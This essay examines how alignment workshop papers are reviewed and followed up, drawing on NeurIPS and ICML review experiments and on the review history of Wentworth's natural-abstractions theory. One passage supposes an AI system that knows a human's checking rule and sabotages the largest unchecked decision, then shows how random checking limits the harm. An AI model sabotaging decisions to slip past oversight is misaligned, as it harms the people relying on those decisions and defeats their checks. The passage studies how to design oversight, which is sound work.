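One famous paper like "Corrigibility" can't show how often short theory papers are followed up. Neither can the submission and acceptance counts that workshop organizers publish, because they don't cover what happens after the decision. Better data exist for full-length papers at the big machine learning conferences. Those data don't give a rate for short theory papers in alignment, but they can help show whether reviewers can predict which papers other people will use.

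### A citation is not follow-up

Follow-up means later work that tests a paper's idea, proves or refutes something in it, or builds on it. Citations are much easier to count, but they don't measure follow-up. Suppose a workshop accepts "The oversight gap", the invented paper about which decisions a human should check, and the following happens over the next few years.

| Later event | Adds a citation? | Is it follow-up? |
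|---|---|---|
| A survey lists the paper among 40 others on human oversight | Yes | No |
| A policy report borrows the phrase "oversight gap" but not the formula | Yes | No |
| The author publishes a 12-page version with a second theorem | Probably | Yes, but by the same person |
| Another group proves that some random checks work better against a system that knows the rule | Yes | Yes, it refutes the paper's advice |
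| A company measures the gap in its own agents' logs and doesn't mention the paper | No | Yes, it is a test |

The paper gets three or four citations. Two of the five events are follow-up by other people, and one of those adds no citation. The policy report is like the paper that cited "Corrigibility" only to explain the word "corrigible".

A refutation should count as a success here, because somebody took the idea seriously enough to find what was wrong with it. If nobody refutes a workshop paper, it may be correct, or nobody may have read it closely.

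The share of papers that are followed up therefore depends on what counts as a follow-up. If any citation counts, almost every decent paper succeeds. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,527 papers submitted to ICML 2023, including many that the conference rejected, and found that half had at least four citations within 16 months. But even "Corrigibility" would have looked like a failure for its first two years if only an experiment by an unconnected group counted.

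Counting later versions is an imperfect way to measure follow-up. A machine learning researcher who works on privacy and security explains in *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?* that people most often submit preliminary work to a workshop and a full version to a conference later. But some authors never planned a full version, and others submit a shortened version of a paper that a conference has already accepted, so the workshop did not lead to the conference paper.

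A missing conference version doesn't mean the idea was bad. The same researcher had a 2020 workshop paper whose full version still wasn't online. He or she left another at the workshop stage because, after ChatGPT came out, it would have needed more experiments to interest a conference. These are one person's impressions, without figures, and theory papers may well follow a different pattern.

### How little nine papers would settle

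The nine workshop papers in the first issue of the ILIAD proceedings look like a convenient sample because they are recent, mostly the right kind of work, and not chosen for being famous. *Proceedings of ILIAD* announced them in April 2025 without listing their titles, but anyone with the issue could search for later versions, experiments and citations by other groups.

Nine papers are too few to estimate the follow-up rate precisely. If three of the nine had been followed up, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the underlying rate when the sample is small, would run from about 12% to 65%. A reviewer couldn't tell from that range whether short theory papers are rarely followed up or usually are. Even if none of the nine had been followed up, a true rate of 30% would be only just compatible with the result.

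It is also too early to tell, because twenty months have passed since the issue came out, and "The Off-Switch Game", the first major response to "Corrigibility", took almost two years to appear. The organizers had already picked these nine papers from a larger pool, so a high follow-up rate might mean either that they chose well or that the pool was good.

### What became of 1,264 rejected papers

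The most useful attempt to trace a complete set of papers is in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS program in 2014. They searched for all 1,264 papers that the conference rejected that year, looking for similar titles that listed the original contact author.

A search for the papers NeurIPS rejected found 680 of them, or 54%. Other venues had published 427 of these, so at least a third of the rejected papers were later published, often quickly. Another 177 were only on arXiv, and 76 were PDFs with no venue. AAAI published 72, helped by a deadline six days after NeurIPS sent its decisions. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the 414 papers NeurIPS accepted.

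The other 584 papers are harder to interpret. Some authors presumably gave up, but a paper whose title changed completely would also be missing. This will be a bigger problem for conceptual papers, because their titles usually name the concept, and authors often rename it between versions.

The figure of a third probably doesn't apply to workshops. A rejected NeurIPS paper is already a full paper, and its authors can send it elsewhere after a week's work. A four-page proposal still needs experiments or a proof of the harder theorem. I would guess that a smaller share of proposals become full papers, but workshops that attract early drafts of planned conference papers could easily have a higher rate.

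### Two committees, one pile of papers

Two NeurIPS experiments tested whether reviewers agree with each other, which helps in judging whether they can predict follow-up. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

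| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (in 2021, including 118 withdrawn papers) | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

In 2021 the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%, so reviewing was better than chance, but not by a huge margin. Some of the disagreement was over borderline papers, and the rate falls to 16% if those count as agreement. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, and each was unanimous.

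The two committees agreed least about which papers to pick for talks or spotlights. One picked 29 and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists, barely more than random selection would produce.

The finding that a second NeurIPS committee would change about half the accepted papers doesn't apply to workshops, because that fraction depends on how many papers a venue accepts. If a workshop accepted 77% of its submissions at random, a second committee doing the same would reject only 23% of the first committee's choices. That is less disagreement than at NeurIPS, even though nobody reviewed the papers. The result about talks and spotlights applies better to workshops, since a workshop that accepts most papers is selective mainly when it chooses a few for talks.

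Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how harsh or lenient each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. They warn against trying to eliminate this disagreement, because committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. It may also be better for reviewers to make different mistakes, so that no kind of paper is rejected every time. This matters for lightly formalized proposals, which a perfectly consistent committee of experimentalists might always reject.

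### Do review scores predict citations?

Reviewers' scores barely predicted how often papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014 would be cited. Cortes and Lawrence compared the average quality score of each of the 414 papers with its citations seven years later, using a logarithmic scale so that a few highly cited papers wouldn't dominate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones.

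That conclusion is slightly oversimplified, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to see. A correlation of 0.22 is also weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in citations. Still, these data don't support the idea that a paper a reviewer scores 8 will be cited more than one scored 7.

Reviewers in 2014 also answered a separate question about whether a paper was merely incremental or different enough from the usual submissions to have a major impact on part of the community. This is much closer to what workshop reviewers want to know about a new framework. The answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, which is small but probably not due to chance. The two committees didn't agree much on this question, and the correlation between their answers was 0.27.

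Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers make reviewers confident and also get more citations. Reviewers may instead feel surest about popular subjects, which have more people around to cite a paper. If clarity is the explanation, people who write conceptual papers may be able to get more citations by writing more clearly, which is easier for them than adding an experiment.

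### Asking the authors

Authors might know better than reviewers which of their papers matter. Just after the ICML deadline in January 2023, Su and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality, and 1,342 did. Because they had to rank their papers, authors couldn't call all of them the best. Su and colleagues then counted citations from July 2023 to November 2024. Papers that authors ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last.

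The table compares average citations for each author's top and bottom paper, ranked either by the author or by reviewers' scores.

| Sorted by | Accepted, top | Accepted, bottom | Rejected, top | Rejected, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Score before authors replied | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, this result depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. It therefore raises the top average in the first row and the bottom average in the second. With 280 authors in the comparison, the paper adds about 3.5 citations to each of those averages even if it appears only once.

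Without that one author, and assuming the author's other papers had few citations, the gap between top and bottom would shrink from about 13.5 to 10 for authors' rankings and grow from about 8 to 11 for final review scores, so the authors' rankings would lose their advantage. That advantage looks much more reliable among rejected papers, because none had more than 253 citations and the reviewers' scores hardly separated the two groups.

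The difference for a typical paper is also smaller than the averages suggest. The median accepted paper had 8 citations if its author ranked it first and 6 if last. For rejected papers, the medians were 3 and 2. Rankings are mostly useful for finding the few highly cited papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had an author who ranked them first, though five had an author who ranked them last.

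Authors are much worse at judging their papers in absolute terms. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, NeurIPS 2021 authors typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 26% were accepted. Coauthors who ranked the same joint papers disagreed roughly a third of the time about which was better.

It isn't clear how much authors' rankings of their own papers would help a workshop. Many people submit only one paper, which leaves nothing to rank. Even at the crowded 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, only 19% of papers had a first author with another first-author submission. The 2023 rankings didn't affect acceptance, but ICML planned to use rankings in its 2026 decisions, which might tempt an author with one safe paper and one doubtful one to rank the doubtful one first. Su and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that honesty is the best strategy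 under certain conditions, but a workshop would have to check that it met them.

### Time, fame and acceptance

All of these citation figures have biases, and most of the biases would be worse for short theory papers.

Recent papers have had little time to be followed up. If half of all short theory papers were eventually followed up, with the waiting times spread evenly over ten years, a count after 16 months, the period Su and colleagues used, would find follow-ups to about 7% of them. The undercount is worse in a growing field, because most of its papers are recent. Of all the submissions to the three editions of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 63% arrived in 2026.

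Well-known authors have more readers, so a citation count partly measures how well known the author is. Su and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing papers by the same author. Few people in alignment write enough short theory papers for this comparison to work, but a study could instead count follow-up by the author's colleagues separately from follow-up by strangers.

In *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), the median ICLR poster has 12 citations and the median rejected paper has 1. Some of that gap exists because reviewers turned down worse papers, and some because acceptance itself attracts readers. The data are rough. They mix papers of very different ages, and some new papers have a count of −1, apparently to mark missing data, which would explain why ICML's rejected papers average −0.3 citations.

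The 2021 experiment could help to separate the two causes. NeurIPS chose at random which papers two committees would review, and it accepted nearly every paper that at least one committee liked. Papers with two committees therefore had about a 34% chance of acceptance, compared with about 23% for papers with one. If the papers with two committees later had more citations on average, the extra acceptances would be the most likely reason. But the second committee would change the outcome for only about one paper in nine, so the effect on the average would be small and hard to detect.

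Workshop papers can become famous. The same analysis lists "Adversarial examples in the physical world", which it marks as "Workshop", as the third most cited paper of ICLR 2017, with 7,407 citations. However, that paper reported experiments that anyone could repeat the same week.

### A study that would answer the question

Much of the data needed for a count is already public. ML Anthology's *ICMLW 2024* lists 1,500 papers from that year's ICML workshops, with links to OpenReview, and its *NeurIPSW 2023* is a similar index for the 2023 NeurIPS workshops. Before looking at citations, two people could independently mark every alignment proposal that uses a little mathematics in these lists.

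Few papers may qualify. If 2% of the ICML papers did, that would be 30, so the study would need several years of workshops. With 200 papers and a follow-up rate of 20%, the 95% interval would be about 15% to 26%, which is narrow enough to be useful. Comparing two kinds of paper, such as those with a theorem and those with only definitions, would take about 200 of each for a good chance of detecting a difference between follow-up rates of 10% and 20%.

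For each paper, the researchers would record later versions, follow-up by the same authors and follow-up by others. They would classify each follow-up as a proof, a refutation, an extension or an experiment. They would have to read the passage around each citation to see whether the citing paper used the idea or only the term. At 15 citations per paper and two minutes per citation, this would take about 100 hours for 200 papers. A language model could do the first pass, with people checking a sample. Searching for papers that used the idea without citing it would take longer and would never be complete, so the follow-up count would be a minimum.

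Whoever counts the follow-ups should repeat the count after two, five and ten years. They should publish the rule for which citations count before they start, because otherwise it would be too tempting to count a borderline citation once they know whose paper it is.

This would give a follow-up rate for accepted papers. Judging whether workshops choose well also requires data on rejected papers, which usually aren't public, so organizers would have to ask authors for permission at submission. To measure the effect of visibility, a workshop with more good papers than space could assign physical posters by lottery. The interpretability workshop had such a surplus in 2026 and gave the extra papers virtual posters.

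The easiest addition would be to ask reviewers for the probability that somebody outside the author's group will test, refute or build on the paper within three years. The usual score for such forecasts is the squared error, so lower is better. A reviewer who says 30% gets 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the true rate is 20%, someone who says 20% for every paper without reading any of them will average 0.16. Reviewers who can't beat that aren't identifying the papers that deserve further work, though they may still be catching errors and improving papers.

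The Alignment Journal would be a natural place to try this. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, its organizers promise to publish aggregate data about their review process and plan to give one or two retrospective awards, such as paper of the year. They could check the forecasts when they look back at old papers to choose the winners.

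## Review practices that tell a new framework from new names for old ideas

Reviewers are bad at predicting which papers other people will use. Judging whether a framework is new should be easier, because they can check it against existing work.

Psychologists have names for the two mistakes to watch for. The jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904 according to Wikipedia, is assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name. The jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley added in 1927, is assuming that two things differ because their names do. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) quotes a complaint that both fallacies waste scientific time, and that people who don't know the history of their subject sometimes reinvent old concepts under new labels.

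When an author relabels an old idea, readers may mistake it for a new one (the jangle fallacy). Readers may also assume that two papers mean the same thing because they use the same word (the jingle fallacy), as with "corrigibility". Nayebi's definition covers all five of the 2015 requirements, but Hudson's basic method meets only four. Two agents that both count as corrigible may therefore differ in whether they would build successors that resist shutdown.

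*Uncovering jingle and jangle fallacies* (2024), the abstract of a conference talk, says psychology still had no formal procedure for spotting new names for old ideas, though it mentions studies of the problem for concepts such as empathy, mindfulness and identity.

### Five questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by restating the claim without the paper's new words. Restated, the theorem in "The oversight gap" is that someone who can check only a few items should check those where a mistake would do the most harm. Auditors already do this, and in computer science it is the easiest case of the knapsack problem, in which every item takes up the same amount of space. The new term adds nothing to the theorem, since the restatement is complete without it.

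Hastily restating a paper in older terms can lose what is new in it. "Logical Induction" resembles the Dutch book argument, about a century old, that a rational person won't accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But a logical inductor only has to avoid being exploited by traders whose strategies a computer can work out reasonably quickly. Without that limit, no program could follow the rule. A reviewer who dismissed the paper as "just Dutch books" would have missed its main idea. Reviewers could guard against this by showing the author the restatement and asking what it leaves out.

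Reviewers can also try to name the closest earlier work and say how the paper differs from it. Naming a work, as Schwarz did with Justin Fisher's theory, gives the author something to check, which "not novel" alone does not. But relabeled ideas are hard to search for. Searching for "oversight gap" won't turn up an auditing textbook, so a reviewer from the wrong field may find nothing and conclude that the idea is new.

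*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* proposes using language models to place psychological concepts in a shared "semantic space", which would show where concepts with different names overlap. This might work for alignment terms too, but someone would still have to check whether two frameworks with similar descriptions have the same theorems.

Reviewers can also ask what result, prediction or method the paper offers that the old terms did not give. Quantilizers pass this test easily because they come with a limit on expected harm. But an author can always add a trivial theorem, so reviewers should look for a result that someone who knew the old terms might have doubted. The test is also unfair to a paper whose main achievement is making an old result much easier to use.

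Changing the formula, as with A = C × O, shows whether any conclusion depends on it. But a conclusion that survives many changes may just be robust, which is a strength, so it is worth changing the assumptions too. Suppose an AI system knows the checking rule and picks one decision to sabotage. If the stakes are 10, 5 and 1 and a human always checks the largest decision, the system can do 5 units of harm by sabotaging the second largest. If the human instead chooses at random, checking the largest two thirds of the time and the second largest one third of the time, the system can do at most about 3.3 units of expected harm. The paper's advice depends on its assumption that the danger stays the same whatever the human checks.

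Finally, a reviewer can ask what would refute the paper's claim that its definition describes something in the world. The question has to be about this claim because nobody can refute a definition or a theorem with a valid proof. Reviewers who press the question too hard will favor ideas that researchers can test on today's systems over ideas about systems that don't exist yet.

### The 2023 review of natural abstractions

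John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who publishes mostly on LessWrong, has spent years on the idea that some concepts are "natural". He thinks that people and AI systems will learn many of the same concepts because some summaries of the world are far more useful than others. For example, you can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of its metal, but you can't estimate the motion of a single atom from a patch on the other side. Rotation speed is redundant information because many parts of the gear carry it, and Wentworth expects natural concepts to be made of such information. If he is right, AI systems will contain concepts that people can recognize, which would make alignment easier.

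Wentworth presented the theory across many posts and often stated its mathematics informally. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner broke the hypothesis into nine claims and checked which ones the theorems supported. They also confirmed their understanding with Wentworth and showed him a draft. The table gives their main findings.

| Claim | Support in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| The telephone theorem: as information passes down a long chain, whatever survives settles down | A proof sketch by Wentworth, which the reviewers turned into a full proof |
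| The generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem: if a few numbers summarize a large system, most of the system follows a simple type of distribution | A proof sketch, which the reviewers turned into a proof except for some technical conditions |
| That theorem also applies to natural abstractions | A failed proof (Wentworth thought the claim was 80% likely to be wrong) |
| Several definitions of abstraction all pick out redundant information | Informal arguments |
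| Natural abstractions are small summaries | Examples and intuition, but no theorem |
| Natural abstractions are distinct and don't blend into one another | Examples and intuition, but no theorem |
| Most cognitive systems learn the same abstractions | Mixed evidence from other people's work on neural networks, but no theorem and no major experiment by Wentworth |

The telephone theorem is a good example of how a correct result can seem to prove more than it does. It takes its name from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Write M₁ for the original message and Mₙ for what the nth player hears. The information that Mₙ carries about M₁ can fall from one player to the next but can't rise, and it can't go below zero, so it must level off. In the limit,

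P(M₁ | Mₙ) = P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁).

In words, moving one more player down the line no longer changes what you can infer about the message. This is true even if every player repeats a million-word message perfectly, so the "summary" that reaches distant players can be the whole message. But some readers, and at times Wentworth, took the theorem to mean that distant parts of a system affect each other only through a small summary. Wentworth had called a claim about small summaries "basically proven", and Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theorems didn't address the size of the summary.

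They also showed that changing the description of a system can change which information is redundant. For example, if two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, you can infer from either one's position which side the other is on, so that information is redundant. If you instead describe the same system by the particles' center of mass and the distance between them, the redundant information disappears, although nothing physical has changed. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory had no rule for deciding which was right.

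The theory also had a gap in its account of what it means for two systems to share a concept. It measured only how much information one variable carried about another. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, so the theory would count the two as equivalent, even though a reader without the key can't use the encrypted one. An AI system could share our concepts in this sense and still be impossible to understand.

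A reader asked in the comments how the hypothesis could be refuted. Under the hypothesis, "most" cognitive systems converge, so any two systems that don't share a concept could be exceptions. The reader also couldn't tell what counted as a cognitive system. No experiment can refute the hypothesis until somebody specifies which systems it covers and how many exceptions it allows.

### What the reviewers asked for and how Wentworth replied

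Chan, Lang and Jenner asked for more experiments, more comparison with earlier work, and more precise statements of ideas after their first introduction. They began the comparison themselves by listing related ideas in machine learning, neuroscience and psychology, as well as the philosophical debate over natural kinds, which are categories that exist independently of human conventions.

They suggested an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The experiment would repeatedly redraw each pixel of an image to fit the others, then test whether the digit and its style survived while the other details disappeared. They warned that this was a starting point with several problems.

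They also doubted that Wentworth could leave the details to other people. He had written that he hoped a mathematician would tidy up one set of results. The telephone theorem had been out for about a year and a half before Chan and Lang wrote the first full proofs of it and its companion.

Wentworth accepted much of the criticism, including the points about encryption and infinite limits, which he said he was already working on. He also admitted he had been overexcited when he called the claim about summaries nearly proven. But he disagreed about the choice of description. Things in our universe mostly affect what is near them, and he expected this to favor descriptions that keep distant places separate. One reviewer replied that it seems very reasonable to describe many particles by their center of mass and their distances from it.

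Wentworth argued that it is a mistake to formalize an idea before finding the right formalism. He thought academics often add arbitrary definitions so that they can present a complete proof, even when the definitions don't fit reality. The reviewer agreed that people can be too precise, but replied that they can also think about important problems for years without producing anything others can use. Wentworth's warning about mathiness is fair, but it doesn't excuse calling a result proven when its main claim isn't part of the theorem.

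A separate, harsher review that month called Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". The list of nine claims is more useful than that verdict because Wentworth or anyone else can use it to work on whatever is missing. One of its writers later called it clearer than any previous account but wasn't sure that the review had much effect, partly because people were discussing natural abstractions less often.

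### What Wentworth and others have proved since

The main theoretical advance came two and a half years later. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or "latents". They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is something Bob could work out from his. The answer involves two conditions on a latent Λ:

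- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know Λ.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is "natural". In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, for example, you can measure the temperature in either of two distant portions, and once you know it, the details of one portion don't help you predict the other any better.

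Bob can always work out Alice's natural latent from his own, at least in the exact case, even though his has to meet only the mediation condition. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so those two functions are independent as well. But they always have the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Bob's latent fixes the value of Alice's.

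Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural, so neither condition can be dropped. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be recoverable whatever Bob chooses, it must be recoverable from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

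Some of these ideas have older names. In the 1970s Peter Gács and János Körner studied how much two people can work out in common when one sees only X₁ and the other only X₂. Aaron Wyner studied the least information needed to make X₁ and X₂ independent. An exact natural latent exists when these two amounts are equal, so the short argument above probably wouldn't surprise an information theorist. The parts that look new are the guarantee for agents with different models and the versions that allow for errors.

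Those versions address the complaint about infinite limits. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and repeats the experiment. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two results differ only about 2% of the time. Either result therefore nearly determines the other, and the theorem still gives a useful bound.

Two of the 2023 criticisms still apply. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a translation from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but not that anyone could compute it in a reasonable time, so the encrypted message remains a problem. They also assume, now explicitly, that the agents agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. And the theorem doesn't show that people or AI systems learn natural latents, which don't exist for every pair of observations.

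In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof of a related result about a weaker kind of natural latent, which the observations don't have to determine. The theorem is that if such a latent exists, then so does one that you can nearly work out from either observation. One step of the proof was invalid, and Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it. They published a new proof in August 2026. This supports the reviewers' argument for precision, because an error in a written proof is much easier to find than an error in an intuition.

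The result also suggests an experiment in which researchers search a dataset for three variables, any one of which makes the other two independent, and then compute what the three have in common. The best evidence that different AI systems learn similar concepts still comes from other researchers. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which suggests that modern neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an overview of the field, lists that study among the area's outputs and estimates that one to ten people work on the subject full-time. The 2024 study tests the broad hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the shared representations meet Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions.

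### The Alignment Forum tries peer review

Wentworth had asked for this kind of criticism two years before he got it. In February 2021, adamShimi announced in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* that he, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret would review Alignment Forum posts in depth. They hoped to learn how to write good reviews for the field and eventually to draft guidelines for an official process. Wentworth offered five of his own posts, including one he claimed captured every key part of what "abstraction" means, and invited people to attack them. He said "this frame is wrong" and "this seems true but not useful" would both be valid objections.

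The second review in the series, by Jérémy Perret, covered Abram Demski's conceptual proposal "Learning Normativity". Demski wanted AI systems to learn norms from human feedback without treating any feedback as completely reliable. Perret asked whether this differed from existing approaches, comparing it with systems that learn people's values, imitate people, seek their approval or follow rules. He concluded that it did, because Demski also wanted systems to learn from feedback about feedback, and feedback about that, without treating any level as beyond question.

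Perret was less convinced by Demski's main example, learning a language, because journalists and novelists follow different norms and there may be no single ideal of correct usage for a system to approach. He also thought that a technical passage on quantilizers belonged in a separate post, and that the proposal didn't explain why its requirements mattered for safety, although Demski had argued in a later post that they did. An author can learn what to fix from these comments, but not from a verdict such as "interesting but preliminary".

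Some people also objected to the trial. One reader wanted reviewers to ask permission first, because an author's friends will read a public review on the forum, and knowing this might discourage people from posting rough ideas. The organizers agreed to routinely notify authors. Another participant doubted that reviews could fix the forum's problems unless the reviewers had better judgment than the authors.

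The guidelines don't seem to have led to an official process. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, part of LessWrong's annual look back at old posts, later credited the three reviewers for their work. But long reviews took a lot of effort and brought little reward. The ILIAD organizers later tried to address this problem by paying reviewers.

### What the written rules ask

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks its reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. It doesn't require novelty. "The oversight gap" could meet the first criterion if it openly presented its rule as an auditing rule applied to AI. If it presented the rule as a discovery, a reviewer could object that the claim was false. Of the written review policies, this one seems the best for dealing with relabeling, because it penalizes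 a false claim of novelty without penalizing a useful restatement. The Alignment Journal, which welcomes work that translates existing ideas, has a policy similar in spirit.

In the checklist for papers at the main NeurIPS conference, authors report whether they have stated every assumption behind their theoretical results and given complete proofs, and whether the claims in the abstract match what the paper does. A reviewer could have used that last item against a claim like Wentworth's about small summaries. But "The oversight gap" would pass the theory item with its three-line proof, because that item covers whether the theorem is sound, not whether the definition is new or useful. The NeurIPS review form has a separate question about how a paper differs from earlier work.

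ICML has asked authors in its position paper track to discuss alternative views, which comes close to asking what would count against their claim. The first NeurIPS position track emphasized whether a paper would start a productive discussion on a timely topic. Engelhardt and Gorman didn't list lack of novelty among their reasons for desk rejection, which makes sense for position papers because an old argument can be worth repeating when circumstances change.

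The chairs also acknowledged that judging position papers is more subjective than researchers are used to. Rejected authors usually got only a few notes explaining the decision. When some authors asked for more detail, the chairs changed their minds about a few papers after what they called "pretty intense" internal debate. When reviewers have to name an earlier work or a missing argument, authors have something specific to appeal against.

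### Do these practices improve reviews?

Nobody seems to have tested the five questions on conceptual papers. The nearest experiments concern checklists and feedback to reviewers.

Checklists have a mixed record. In two randomized trials that Benjamin Speich and colleagues reported in 2023, medical journals reminded peer reviewers of the most important items in a reporting guideline, but the reminders didn't make the published articles more complete. At NeurIPS in 2024, an AI assistant checked authors' answers to the conference's checklist before submission. Most of the authors who answered a survey found it useful, but the organizers showed that authors could get better ratings by inventing justifications. An author could similarly game a question about the closest earlier work by naming a paper that is easy to improve on.

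*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes the best evidence on feedback to reviewers, a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 in which a language model commented on more than 20,000 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted suggestions about any comments it had flagged as problematic, which the reviewer was free to ignore. About 27% of the reviewers who got feedback revised their reviews, which became about 80 words longer on average. People who compared the two versions without knowing which was which tended to find the revised one more informative.

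Some of that improvement may be an illusion. *Reviewer No. 2*, a report by Gurevych, Rogers and colleagues on a 2024 seminar about peer review, summarizes research by Alexander Goldberg and others showing that people rate longer reviews more highly even when the extra length is useless. Still, a system like ICLR's could easily prompt a reviewer who writes "not novel" to name the earlier work, and the trial suggests that a fair number of reviewers would respond.

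Letting a language model answer the question itself would be riskier. Gurevych and colleagues also mention an unpublished test in which researchers pasted together parts of several papers, and AI reviewers failed to notice that the result was nonsense. Today's models are much better, so the test needs repeating. A good version for conceptual papers would be to rename every term in a known theorem and check whether human and AI reviewers recognize it.

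The ACL 2023 conference on language processing replaced the usual overall recommendation with separate scores for soundness and excitement. Anna Rogers counted this among the conference's most successful innovations, based on surveys of reviewers and area chairs. Separate scores would let a reviewer of a lightly formalized proposal record that the theorem is correct without endorsing the framework. But they wouldn't necessarily make reviewers agree. At NeurIPS in 2014, two committees reviewing the same papers gave only weakly correlated answers on whether a paper might have a major impact.

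There seems to be no comparable figure for whether reviewers agree that a concept is new. The two outside reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" disagreed about whether earlier work on unbounded delays existed, but one of them could settle that by citing a theorem. Disagreements about whether a difference between two concepts matters will be harder to settle. Organizers could measure this kind of disagreement by asking several reviewers of a paper to name its closest predecessor independently. If they all named different works, a verdict of "not novel" from one of them would deserve little weight.

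### When a new name helps

A new name can also help people combine results from separate fields. After the 2023 review appeared, a colleague of Wentworth's noticed that natural abstractions resembled one physicist's research. Some physicists explain that large objects seem to have definite properties because many separate parts of the environment carry the same information about them. This is also a theory of redundancy, and it had the same problem with the choice of description. The physicists required the answer to stay the same when each patch of space is redescribed separately, but did not require this when distant patches are mixed together. Their requirement is close to Wentworth's own reply but more precise.

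Causal diagrams are a more famous example. In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright drew causes as arrows between variables, and for decades one could have called the arrows merely a way of drawing equations. In the 1990s Judea Pearl showed how to use such diagrams to work out which variables a researcher should control for. Reviewers who demanded a new result from every diagram before then would have discouraged a notation that proved extremely useful. Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, though, and most new notations never prove useful.

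During the Alignment Forum's trial, Wentworth wrote that much of the work there is exploratory and that people need to be able to discuss ideas before they have worked out the details. He therefore wanted authors to ask for a severe review only when they were confident in a result. Collman worried that early reviews might favor research directions that are clear and easy to justify over ones that are less clear and harder to justify but might turn out better.

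Workshops could adopt Wentworth's suggestion by having authors mark each submission as a sketch or a claim to a new result. Reviewers would ask all five questions about a claim. For a sketch, they would restate the idea and name the closest earlier work, but wouldn't yet demand a result that couldn't be derived in the old terms. Learning of that earlier work can save an author months. Authors would have some reason to call everything a sketch, so the organizers would have to reserve talks for papers that had passed the stricter review.
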